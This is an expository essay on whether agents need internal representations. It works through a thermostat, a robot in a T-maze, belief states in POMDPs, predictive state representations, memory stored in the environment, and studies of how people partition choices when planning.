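# Internal representations, external states, and agency without representations

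## Internal states, external states, and doing without representations

An agent is a system that receives inputs and acts in ways that an observer can describe as pursuing some outcome. People, animals, and many robots and computer programs are agents in this sense. Cognitive scientists usually explain an agent's behaviour using representations, which are internal states that stand in for things outside the agent. Over the past few decades, some philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have argued that much behaviour, perhaps all of it, can be explained without representations. Their dispute with the mainstream is about how an agent's internal states relate to the world around it, a relation that a household thermostat can illustrate.

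For a simple mechanical thermostat set to 20 °C, the external state is the condition of the world outside the device, in as much detail as the model allows. Here, that is the temperature of the room and the time of day. The internal state is a condition of the device itself that affects what it does next. In this case, a metal strip bends with the temperature and holds an electrical contact closed or open. The action is to run the heater or leave it off.

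| Room temperature | Time of day | Contact (internal state) | Heater (action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 °C | morning | closed | on |
| 18.3 °C | evening | closed | on |
| 19.9 °C | morning | closed | on |
| 20.0 °C | morning | open | off |
| 22.6 °C | evening | open | off |
| 24.9 °C | evening | open | off |

Suppose the model covers temperatures from 15.0 to 24.9 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, and distinguishes only morning from evening. That makes 100 × 2 = 200 external states. The contact has two positions, each of which corresponds to 100 external states.

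A coarse-graining is a mapping that treats some different detailed states as the same. Formally, it is a function f from the set W of external states to the set Z of internal states, where f(w₁) = f(w₂) for at least two different states w₁ and w₂. The external state determines the position of the contact, but knowing only that the contact is closed leaves 100 external states possible. How much a coarse-graining discards also depends on the initial description. If we record temperature to hundredths of a degree, W grows to 2,000 states, though the thermostat does not change.

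Work on artificial agents adds one more link to the chain. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, describe an observation process b: W → O, which turns the state of the world into sensor readings, and an inference process h: O → Z, which turns the readings into an internal state. They stress that the agent builds its internal state from the readings and not directly from the world. So if two states of the world produce the same readings, no inference from those readings alone can tell them apart. (They call everything in Z a representation. On the stricter usage adopted here, an internal state may or may not be one.)

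Coarse-graining is often useful, since an agent has no reason to track differences that don't affect its task. However, Dean and colleagues report a suggestion that agents which learn to ignore certain changes in the world become good at a small set of tasks and struggle with new ones. Similarly, a thermostat contact that treats 15.0 and 19.9 °C alike is sufficient for switching a heater on but doesn't help in deciding how hard to run it.

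What remains is the choice of action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or for each history, meaning the full sequence of what the agent has sensed and done so far. Write the policy as π: Z → A, where A is the set of actions, and then join the steps together:

e(w) = π(h(b(w)))

The rule e takes a state of the world and returns an action. It describes the agent's behaviour externally, without reference to anything inside the agent. For the thermostat, e is "heater on below 20 °C, otherwise off".

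It is not always so easy. Many real thermostats leave a gap between switching on and switching off, say on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. At 20.0 °C the contact may then be in either position, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The present temperature no longer settles the action, and the description has to take in some of the history as well. (A robot at a junction, the next case, brings out the exact condition under which an external description suffices.)

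### What makes an internal state a representation

Nothing so far makes the contact a representation. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, minimally characterises a representation as an internal "stand in", a state or process that is about something and can initiate and guide the agent's dealings with the world. Theorists also widely agree that a representation must be able to misrepresent, as Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation*.

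A person with an umbrella meets all of these conditions. At breakfast she hears a forecast of rain, and she leaves the house with an umbrella under a clear sky. The external state includes the weather when she leaves and at noon, the internal state is her belief that it will rain, and the action is carrying the umbrella. There is no rain yet for her to respond to, so the belief stands in for it. She carries the umbrella because of this belief, which is false if the day stays dry.

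Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality", which in this technical sense has little to do with doing things on purpose. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century Austrian psychologist, thought it distinguished mental phenomena from everything else. The content of a representation is what it presents as being the case. In this example the content is that it will rain, so the representation is correct if it rains and incorrect otherwise. None of this explains how a brain state comes to be about the weather, and Schlosser concedes that aboutness needs explaining as much as representation does.

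Representation should require the possibility of error because a link between an internal state and an external one is very easy to establish. Martínez considers a toy theory, which nobody has ever held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb may cause the same internal state. On the toy theory, that state would mean "red, or else white under a red bulb", and it could never be false. The problem comes from coarse-graining. When several external states lead to the same internal state, something other than causation has to determine which of them the internal state is about.

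The requirement of guidance also excludes tree rings. They track the tree's age, and a forester can use them to work it out, but as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree uses them. The thermostat meets the requirement because its contact controls the heater. It is harder to settle whether the contact can be *wrong*. A candle held near the strip will turn the heater off in a cold room. This could be a mistake about the room or a correct response to a hot strip, and we need a theory of content to decide which. The frog's prey detector is the classic test for such theories.

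Some representations do more than stand in for a single fact. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by running a model. He starts from an engineer who predicts whether a bridge will hold. The engineer translates the external situation into words or numbers, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a bridge or a forecast. Machines go through the same three steps. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that closely follows the water level at a given place. For Craik, a model should have a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He hypothesized that nervous systems also use such models. An organism that carried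 in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arrive.

Craik acknowledged that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from its original, and that a symbol or neural pattern is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct kinds of thing. He also described the anatomical evidence of his day as scanty. Much of his case rests on how useful a model would be, which is some reason to look for one in the brain but doesn't prove that it is there.

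A modern descendant of the idea is the structural representation, which guides behaviour by resembling the layout of its target, as a map does. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, set four conditions for it. The state must correspond in structure to something relevant to the task, and that correspondence must guide action. The system must also be able to use the state "offline", when its target is absent, and to detect a mismatch between the two. The maps that rats appear to use to navigate are the standard example. The thermostat fails the conditions because no part of it compares the contact with the room. But Lee and Calder present the conditions as sufficient for representation, not necessary, so a system that fails them may still have representations of some other kind.

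Whether a simple agent has representations depends largely on how strictly we define the term. Martínez reports broad agreement that pebbles in a river are not representations and that some of the activity in the brain's visual pathways probably is representational. Researchers disagree about intermediate cases, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals by which bacteria respond to their own numbers. A strict enough definition rules out representations in almost any simple agent, while a loose enough one grants them to the thermostat.

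### Three claims that people run together

To say that an agent does without representations may mean any of the following:

- The modelling claim: someone can model the agent's behaviour without mentioning representations.
- The explanatory claim: the best explanation of the behaviour does not mention them either.
- The absence claim: the agent has no representations.

The absence claim does not follow from the modelling claim. Suppose we compare the mechanical thermostat with a second device, whose processor stores the room's temperature as a number and compares it with 20. The two devices do the same thing across all 200 external states, so a single external description fits both. If leaving something out of that description showed that it did not exist, the second device would have no stored number, but an engineer can read that number off its memory chip. The rule e(w) leaves out the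 middle steps because it joins the functions together, so we would have to look inside the device to find out whether those steps involve representations.

The modelling claim does not establish the explanatory one either. The rule "heater on below 20 °C" predicts well until someone interferes with the mechanism. If the strip is bent, the heater starts to come on at 17 °C, even though nothing in the room has changed. A person who knows about the strip can explain the change and predict what another bend would do. This better explanation mentions an internal state, the shape of the strip, but no representation, because it does not depend on what the shape means. Opponents of representation can therefore accept internal states and object only to giving those states content.

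Some behaviour seems possible to explain without representations. One could explain how a fielder catches a ball by supposing that she estimates its starting position and acceleration, computes where it will land and runs there. An alternative, which Martínez takes from the embodied tradition in cognitive science, is that she runs so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity. This keeps the task simple all the way to the catch, and she doesn't need to compute a landing point. Even if the second explanation is better, it would be odd to conclude that the fielder has no representations, since she may also remember the score and be planning her next throw.

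Writers on both sides recognise this gap between the explanatory claim and the absence claim. Lee and Calder observe that one can hold that representations really exist and deny only that they matter to every type of explanation. In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Chemero (2000), who set out to defend anti-representationalism, divides the opposition to representation into a thesis about what exists and a thesis about knowledge and explanation. He gives reasons to think that the first is false and that the second might turn out to be true.

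The explanatory claim is still some evidence for the claim that an agent has no representations. Schlosser remarks that the argument for seeking explanations without representations would also be the main reason for believing that there are none. If such explanations worked for everything an agent ever did, there would be little reason to credit it with representations. An instrumentalist, who holds that a system has beliefs in so far as attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour, might then see no gap between the two claims. But a single well-chosen example is not enough for this argument, which depends on the whole range of an agent's behaviour.

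Schlosser thinks that doing without representations fails to explain human planning. Someone might decide to take a holiday in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. She may never have done this before, so habit does not explain her plan. The plan is also too vague to correspond to any particular action, so a disposition to perform that action does not explain it either. Her surroundings change constantly between the decision and the journey, so something fairly stable inside her has to preserve the plan. Schlosser concludes that representation is the only plausible explanation available, though he grants that he has not shown the alternatives to be impossible. He also allows that a very simple intention, such as the intention to invite a friend to dinner when one sees her at work, may be only a disposition. The umbrella example looks uncomfortably similar, since the forecast may only have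 created a tendency to pick the umbrella up at the door.

The opposite inference is no more reliable. Representationalists can usually redescribe skilled movement, such as playing guitar chords, in terms of unconscious representations that control the muscles. Schlosser says this reply yields only a stand-off, since it just adds one possible explanation to another.

Even radical opponents of representation seldom assert the absence claim about people. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whom Raleigh discusses in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, argue that ascribing content to parts of a brain is a confusion, but they accept that language users have thoughts that can be true or false. Raleigh defends the milder position that explanations in psychology need not always invoke content, and argues against the stronger one with Daniel Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. It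 helps to say that one part of the calculator subtracts and another carries the one. At a small enough scale such talk stops being useful and a purely physical description replaces it, but that does not show that the talk explained nothing.

### Where the dispute came from

Behaviourists tried to do without representations long before roboticists did. They traditionally held that to ascribe a mental state to someone is to ascribe a disposition to behave in certain ways. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, the rise of behaviourism worked against Brentano's approach in the English-speaking world, and interest in representation revived only with the cognitive revolution later in the twentieth century. Craik had published his hypothesis in 1943, well before that revival, and the idea that minds compute over internal representations later became the mainstream view. Opposition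 to it grew in the 1990s. Rodney Brooks built robots that moved about without a symbolic model of their surroundings, and the philosopher Timothy van Gelder proposed the governor of a steam engine as a better model of cognition than the digital computer. Unlike the behaviourists, many of the new critics were willing to study what happens inside the agent. They described it with differential equations or wiring diagrams, but denied that it had to represent anything.

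Their examples and the more recent theorems and experiments on artificial agents raise the same two questions. Can one model the behaviour without representations, and if so, how much must the description of the surroundings contain? If such a model succeeds, does that show that the agent has no representations, or only that the model can omit them?

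## A robot at a junction: replacing memory by a description of the surroundings

A robot starts each run beside a lamp that shows red or green with equal probability. When the robot moves off, the lamp goes dark. The robot drives down a plain corridor to a junction, where it must turn left if the lamp was red and right if it was green. The run then ends, and an experimenter resets everything for the next one.

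Machine-learning researchers call this kind of task a T-maze. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker used a version in which a "road sign" at the start gives the position of a goal and every square of the corridor produces the same sensor reading. He wanted a task that was hard only because of the delay between the sign and the turn.

| What the robot uses at the junction | How it chooses | Success |
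|---|---|---|
| Present surroundings only | always turns left, or tosses a coin | 50% |
| One bit of memory | turns according to the stored colour | 100% |
| Full history | turns according to the first reading on record | 100% |
| A chalk line on the wall | turns to the side that has the line | 100% |

The junction looks the same after red as after green, so a robot that uses only its present surroundings has to treat the two cases alike. If it always turns left, it succeeds only in the runs that began with red. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a robot that turns left with probability p succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that a robot with a fixed action for each observation tends to get trapped in loops, and that a random choice can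 free it. But the robot at the junction chooses only once, so it has no loop to escape.

One bit of memory solves the problem. The robot's internal state is either R or G. The lamp sets the state, and it does not change in the corridor. At the junction, the robot turns left if the state is R and right if it is G.

The robot can't reach the junction wall from the lamp, so it has to draw the chalk line along the way. It starts the line on the left wall if the lamp is red and on the right wall if the lamp is green. Whenever it senses a line beside it, it extends the line as it drives. At the junction it turns to the marked side. Each step depends only on what the robot senses at that moment, and the method works as long as someone wipes the walls between runs.

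Simulated agents behave much as one would expect from this analysis. *More Than Irrational*, a 2025 paper, gave agents different memory limits in a T-maze where they had to make a detour to see the cue. An agent with perfect memory made the detour and then went straight to the correct end. One with a 70% chance of losing its memory learned to go back and check. An agent with no memory learned to skip the detour and guess, which was sensible because it would have forgotten the cue before reaching the junction.

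### When the internal state drops out

The thermostat's sensing, inference and action combined into a single function of the external state. The same step works for any representation, however elaborate, that depends only on how the world is now. If an agent forms a representation r(w) of the present external state w and then applies a policy π, its action is

a = π(r(w)) = e(w)

Anyone who knows e can predict the action without knowing r. A robot that built a detailed three-dimensional model of the junction from its camera image, and consulted the model before turning, would have such an e too. As with the two thermostats, the existence of e does not tell us whether anything inside is a representation. The function does inherit the coarseness of r: if r(w₁) = r(w₂), then e(w₁) = e(w₂). (Who decides which states W should distinguish in the first place is a question for the next case.)

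Memory complicates this. The internal state now depends on its own previous value as well as on the latest reading o and the last action:

zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁), aₜ = π(zₜ)

Call a pair (w, z) reachable if some run puts the world in state w while the robot is in state z. A function e of the present surroundings can reproduce the robot's behaviour if and only if no two reachable pairs share the same w but lead to different actions. If two such pairs exist, e(w) would need two values. If there are none, we can define e(w) as the action the robot always takes when the world is in w.

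The robot's memory can differ in the same surroundings without violating the condition, as long as its action is the same. In the corridor the robot may be in memory state R or G, but it drives forward either way, so "drive forward in the corridor" is accurate. The condition fails only at the junction, where the robot turns left in R and right in G.

A richer description of the surroundings can restore the function as long as the past has left some trace outside the robot. If the lamp stayed lit, the robot could not see it from the junction, but an observer with a view of the whole maze could, and "turn left if the lamp is red" would fit every run. The same is true of the T-maze in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), where the agent starts in one of two corridors that look the same to it after the first square. An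 observer who knows which corridor the agent is in can predict what a successful agent will do.

Such a rule can predict well and still misdescribe how the robot works. If someone switches the lit lamp from red to green while the robot is halfway down the corridor, the rule predicts a right turn, but the robot turns left. In terms of the condition, switching the lamp has made a new pair reachable, with a green lamp outside and R inside.

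### The full history, and what it costs

A description of the past works far more widely than a description of the present. Suppose that the robot is deterministic and always starts in the same internal state z₀. The first reading then determines z₁, and with it the first action. These and the second reading determine z₂, and so on. After t steps the internal state is a function of the readings alone, because the actions follow from them too, and so we can write

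aₜ = e*(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

Both provisos matter, because a robot with a hidden switch that reverses its turns could go left or right after identical readings, depending on how someone had set the switch before the record began. If a component in the robot behaves randomly, the history may give only a probability for each action. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, allow for this by defining an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. They single out the agents whose behaviour a finite set of internal states can reproduce.

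The drawback is size. If the robot's sensors have five possible readings (red lamp, green lamp, plain wall, junction, obstacle), there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible sequences over 20 steps. The robot needs two memory states, whereas a table with one line for each sequence would take about three years to write out at a million lines a second.

This comparison makes a rule based on the history look somewhat more complex than it needs to be. In a plain corridor of fixed length, only two of those sequences ever occur, and a function need not be written as a table. It can be a short rule such as "turn left if the first reading was red." But to apply this rule at the junction, the robot still needs a reading from many steps ago, so it must have kept that reading somewhere.

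Keeping only the most recent readings doesn't work in general. If the corridor is longer than ten squares, the last ten readings at the junction don't include the lamp. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the length of the window. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, count (|A||O|)ⁿ possible states for a window of n action-observation pairs, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. With three actions and five observations, a 20-step window has about 3.3 × 10²³ possible states.

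How much of the history does an agent really need? Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, answer this for an agent that has to reproduce a given behaviour, again assuming deterministic memory updates from a fixed start. They call two histories compatible if both end in the same observation and require the same action now, and if they remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both of them. A continuation that could follow only one of them doesn't count, because the new observations will then tell the two apart. An agent may merge compatible histories and must keep incompatible ones apart. (This gives the exact minimum when compatibility is transitive. Sometimes A is compatible with B and B with C, but A conflicts with C, and the minimum is then harder to find.)

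In the robot's corridor, the red history and the green history require the same action now but different actions at the junction. They are therefore incompatible, and the robot must remember one bit as it passes every blank wall, even though its actions there don't depend on that bit. In an example from Li and colleagues, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. It needs two bits while it waits, one after grasping and none after placing. If a display will show the slot again in time, the robot need not remember it. Similarly, a second lamp at our junction would remove the need for memory in the corridor. On two existing benchmarks, one of them a T-maze, Li and colleagues find that the memory requirement stays the same however long the agent must wait.

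Delay does make the solution harder to learn. Bakker compared three learning systems on corridors of 5 to 70 squares. One used long short-term memory, a neural network with gated cells that can hold a value for many steps, and it succeeded in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 squares. Another had a single bit that it could switch on and off, which was all the memory the task required, but it did worst. In Li and colleagues' experiments, none of the 32 runs that had to carry two or three bits over a delay of 100 steps met their standard. The amount of memory a task requires is thus a poor guide to whether a given system will learn what to store.

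### An unreliable lamp

Now suppose that a charger is out of sight on one side of the junction, equally likely to be on the left or the right. A red lamp means left and a green lamp means right, but the lamp shows the correct colour only 80% of the time. Even with a perfect memory, the robot can no longer be certain which turn leads to the charger.

Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by its sets of world states, actions and observations, together with three functions. These give the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for taking an action in a state, and the probability of each observation given an action and the state it led to. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent receives the observations but never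 the states.

A belief state is a probability distribution over the states that the agent cannot observe. For our robot a single number is enough, the probability that the charger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. After one red reading, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

If the robot looks again and the lamp independently shows red a second time, the probability becomes

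(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

Each red reading multiplies the odds on "left" by four and each green reading divides them by four, so a red and a green together bring the robot's belief back to 0.5. This requires the readings to be independent. If the lamp's colour is drawn once per run and then stays fixed, looking again adds no information, and the belief stays at 0.80.

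The general update also allows for changes in the world. Write β(s) for the probability that the agent assigns to state s. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

β′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) β(s) / P(o | a, β)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying it by the factor in front gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

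In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands somewhere in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, which it would recognise, and the others look identical. At first, the robot assigns a probability of one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. A move east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot west, and a wall at either end stops it. After one move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's view has been the same throughout, but it now has good reason to think that it is in square 4, at the eastern end.

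An agent can discard the history once it has the belief state because, by the Markov property, the past affects future observations and rewards only through the present state. To predict the outcome of any sequence of actions, we predict it for each possible present state and average the results using β. Two histories that give the same β therefore give the same predictions for every plan, and the same best plan. Updating β requires only the old β, the action and the new observation, so the two histories will still give the same β after the same later actions and observations. For example, the sequence red, green, red gives 0.80, as a single red does, so the robot can forget which of them occurred without making worse predictions or choices.

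The belief state is enough for choosing well only if the agent has a correct model of the world and calculates the belief correctly. Even then, it may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. A robot that always trusted its first look would treat "red, green" and "green, red" differently, although both leave the belief at 0.5, so an observer would need to know the order to predict its behaviour.

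An agent usually needs to know more than the most probable state. In a puzzle that Kaelbling and colleagues analyse, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85, and after two, with probability 0.97. The most probable state is the same in both cases, but the best action is to listen again after one sound and to open the right-hand door after two. Over a long series of such choices, the best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other.

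An agent can follow that policy with only a counter, without storing any probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues show that in many problems one can convert the best policy into a graph of this kind. The agent keeps track of its current node, takes the action attached to it, and uses the next observation to choose which node to move to. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, so a less reliable sense requires more memory.

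*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that because the true state is generally hidden, competent behaviour requires an internal belief over possible states and a way to update it. The counter behaves optimally but contains no probability distribution over the tiger's possible locations. Arguably, each position of the counter corresponds to a range of beliefs, and Kaelbling and colleagues describe the current node as a sufficient representation of the belief. On that reading the claim survives, but "belief" then means any internal state that distinguishes the histories the agent needs to tell apart, and it remains open whether the counter is *about* the tiger.

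### Memory on the wall

The chalk line shows that something outside the agent can separate the histories. *Learning Policies with External Memory* applies this idea to machine learning by dividing an agent into memory bits and a learner with no memory of its own. The learner receives the latest observation and the current bits, and its actions include changing the bits. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the learner makes the whole agent behave optimally. In *The act of remembering* (2020), agents of this design with new forms of external memory performed better and trained faster than the same agents with long short-term memory.

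Martin and colleagues formalize marks in the environment as artifacts, which are observations that guarantee that some different observation came before them. A folded page corner is one, because the reader must have seen the page unfolded earlier. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete an observation from that history without losing information about what the agent will observe next. For our robot, a line on the left wall guarantees that the lamp was red, so we can delete the lamp reading. The guarantee must hold every time. If the walls sometimes carry lines from previous runs, the chalk is no longer an artifact, though following it may still beat guessing.

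They also trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with and without a visible path. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the shortest path than one with 64 weights per action and no path. They take this as evidence that the agent has moved some of its memory into the environment. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters, rather than the agent, drew the path, so it is more like a signpost than a chalk mark. In another experiment the path builds up as the agent moves, which is closer to the robot's case. They also measure memory by the number of weights the agent can learn, not by how much information it carries from one step of a run to the next.

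### State as a set of predictions

A belief state requires a list of the hidden states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a strong assumption, since the agent has to know which states are possible even though it cannot observe them. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed an alternative that refers only to actions and observations.

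The basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions paired with observations. Its prediction is the probability that those observations will occur, in order, if the agent takes those actions. For the robot at the junction, one test is "turn left and find the charger". After a single red reading from the unreliable lamp, the prediction is 0.80. The belief state contains the same number, but there it is the probability of a hidden fact about the maze, whereas here it is the probability of something the robot would observe. The prediction for turning right is 1 minus this, so one test is enough. In general, a predictive state representation is a list of predictions that can be used to calculate the prediction for every other test.

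Littman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a row of five positions. One action, "float", moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The other, "reset", sends it to the right-hand end and produces the observation 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise. The chance that a reset produces a 1 is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. A fixed-length window of recent actions and observations, however long, can't always give this chance exactly, because a window full of floats doesn't show how long ago the last reset was. The system can be tracked exactly with two predictions: the chance of a 1 if it resets now, and the chance if it floats once and then resets.

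Updating those two numbers takes a non-linear calculation. With only linear formulas, this system needs five tests, as many as it has positions. Littman and colleagues prove that the linear version never needs more tests than the number of states in the smallest POMDP of the same system.

Singh and colleagues reach the same idea by starting with an infinite table that has a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. If two rows are identical, the difference between their histories never matters for prediction. The table's rank is the smallest number of columns from which one can obtain all the others by scaling and adding, and it equals the number of tests that a linear predictive state needs. The predictive approach covers every system that a POMDP with a finite number of states can model, because a POMDP with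 k states has a table of rank k or less. It also covers some systems of rank 3 that no such POMDP can model.

A predictive state coarse-grains histories by grouping together all the pasts that give the same predictions. This removes the reference to hidden states, but the agent still needs memory. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) describes the agent as remembering the vector of predictions instead of the history, and Littman and colleagues update their predictive state at each step from its previous value. An agent that actually stored such predictions would also be an awkward example for an opponent of representation, because a prediction is about something that has not happened yet and may turn out to be false.

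### Whether the memory has gone

A trivial way to guarantee that a function of the present always works is to count the robot's own memory as part of the world. Let the external state be the pair (w, z). The action is then a function of the external state, because the pair contains z, and no two reachable situations can violate the condition. The description now refers only to "the state of the world", but that state still includes a memory cell set to R.

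This is easy to do by accident. A robot could store the colour in its position by keeping close to the left wall after red and to the right wall after green. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can hide information in the robot's pose in this way, and they check for it before treating the internal code as all of the memory. In the grid world that Dean and colleagues use as their running example, world states differ only in the agent's position. By that convention, the robot that keeps to a wall needs no memory, and a function of w predicts every turn.

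It is also unclear whether the chalk mark is part of the agent or part of its surroundings. If we move the mark to the opposite wall while the robot is in the corridor, the robot will make the wrong turn, just as it would if we flipped its internal bit. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the learner has no memory, but an agent that includes both the learner and the external bits does. Anyone who claims that an external description suffices therefore has to say where the agent ends before writing the description.

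A description in terms of history avoids the objection that it hides the memory cell in the surroundings, but it doesn't explain how the lamp affects the turn. By the time the robot turns, the lamp has been dark for many steps, so it can affect the turn only through something that lasted in between. If the walls are bare and the robot's position is the same in both cases, that something is inside the robot. The success of a history-based model here is therefore a reason to look for an internal state. It is harder to say whether that state is a representation. The bit seems to stand in for a colour that is no longer there, and with the unreliable lamp it can steer the robot away from the charger. An opponent will answer that a lever would do the same job if the red lamp pushed it to one side and it later turned the wheels, and that calling the lever "wrong" only expresses our disappointment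 with the turn.

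## People planning a meal or a route: who divides the world into states

To describe an agent externally, an observer first needs a list of external states. For the robot at the junction, the experimenter supplied a list consisting of the colour of the lamp and the robot's place in the maze. Designers of artificial agents usually supply one too. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) mentions a list for chess that covers the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether the king or a rook has already moved. It adds that designers tend to assume such a list approximates one true set of states.

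A person deciding what to have for lunch has to divide the possibilities into states herself, because nobody gives her a list. She could sort the possibilities by price, distance or how spicy the food is, and how she sorts them may affect what she ends up eating.

### Meat or dairy

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and kept the law that separates meat from dairy. Masha is now an atheist, and her conscious thoughts, feelings and speech all fit a secular life. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts her days from sunset. If she began by asking "spicy or not?", she might well eat something else.

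Aronowitz uses the term "state space" for the way a person divides up situations and actions when planning. This partition puts each situation or action into exactly one group, and the groups are coarse enough to make planning manageable. The surroundings more or less determine the partition in a simple bet, but not in an open-ended choice. The person's concepts don't determine it there either, since someone can know what jai alai is without ever considering playing it.

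The partition also affects what an observer should predict. Aronowitz imagines two friends playing tic-tac-toe, only one of whom has played before. The experienced player considers the board and the overall score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. The novice watches her friend's face for a wince. A change in the lighting could therefore alter the novice's next move but not her friend's, even if the two agree about everything else.

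Aronowitz accepts that some agents' state spaces merely reflect values located elsewhere. If an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes quickly, the reward, the mazes and the computation required together determine the best partition, so we learn nothing more about the robot's goals from it. People's partitions have other sources. In an experiment Aronowitz cites, Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim asked people to press a key whenever a new event began in a video. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when a moving object turns, were more likely than German speakers to press it at a turn. Masha's partition comes from her own past. Aronowitz concludes that it is part of what she values, rather than just a leftover habit, and that she is therefore ambivalent. Masha could resolve this by dropping the old question or by coming to care about the law again.

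The evidence supports the claim that people's partitions have causes other than their present goals. It gives much less support to the claim that partitions are values, since French speakers presumably don't value changes of direction. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether past values persist in how people divide possibilities, and she is unsure how intuitive some of her verdicts are. But even the weaker claim is a problem for an external description, because if Masha's partition follows neither from her surroundings nor from her current goals, an observer can't work it out from those alone.

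### Mazes with seven obstacles

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people simplify a problem before solving it. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Every maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles, all visible from the start. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

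The model behind the experiment assumes that a person plans with a "construal", a subset of the obstacles. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals. For each one, the model finds the best plan for a maze that contains only those obstacles, and then calculates how well that plan would do in the real maze. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is the utility of following the plan in the real maze, at a cost of 1 per step, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Suppose that the best route takes 12 steps and that a person has to consider two obstacles to find it. Leaving aside a small discount on later steps, that construal has a value of −12 − 2 = −14. Adding an irrelevant obstacle lowers the value to −15. Leaving out one of the two relevant obstacles saves 1, but the plan may then run straight into it.

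The model uses these values to calculate the probability that a person will consider each obstacle. Across the 84 obstacles in the first experiment, people tended to report high awareness of those with a probability above one half, and the association was fairly strong (an effect size of 0.52).

People might remember an obstacle simply because they moved past it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for finding it. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one in each pair had been in the maze. One control group looked at the same patterns without planning a route, and another followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the analysis accounted for both control groups. In another version, participants had to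 move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and they were more likely to inspect those the model rated as useful. The researchers also compared the model with ten rival predictors, including distance from the route and by-products of ordinary search. On each of nine measures, leaving out their model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

None of this shows how people find a good construal. The model finds one by making 128 plans, which is much more work than making one plan with all seven obstacles, and Ho and colleagues warn against reading the procedure as a description of human thought. A construal keeps every position in the maze and changes only what the person expects to happen when she moves, so it does not merge states within a single maze. However, if she leaves out an obstacle, the maze with it and the maze without it pose the same problem for her, so the construal merges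 those two mazes.

*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, a later paper in eLife, reanalysed these data and added an eye-tracking experiment. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too, whether or not the neighbours mattered, which the original model does not predict. A revised model, which averages the relevance of obstacles within three squares of each other, fitted the reports better in all three data sets, though in the new experiment it did no better when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the screen. What people leave out therefore depends partly on how visual attention spreads, as well as on what is useful. This gives Aronowitz another source of partitions that has little to do with a person's goals.

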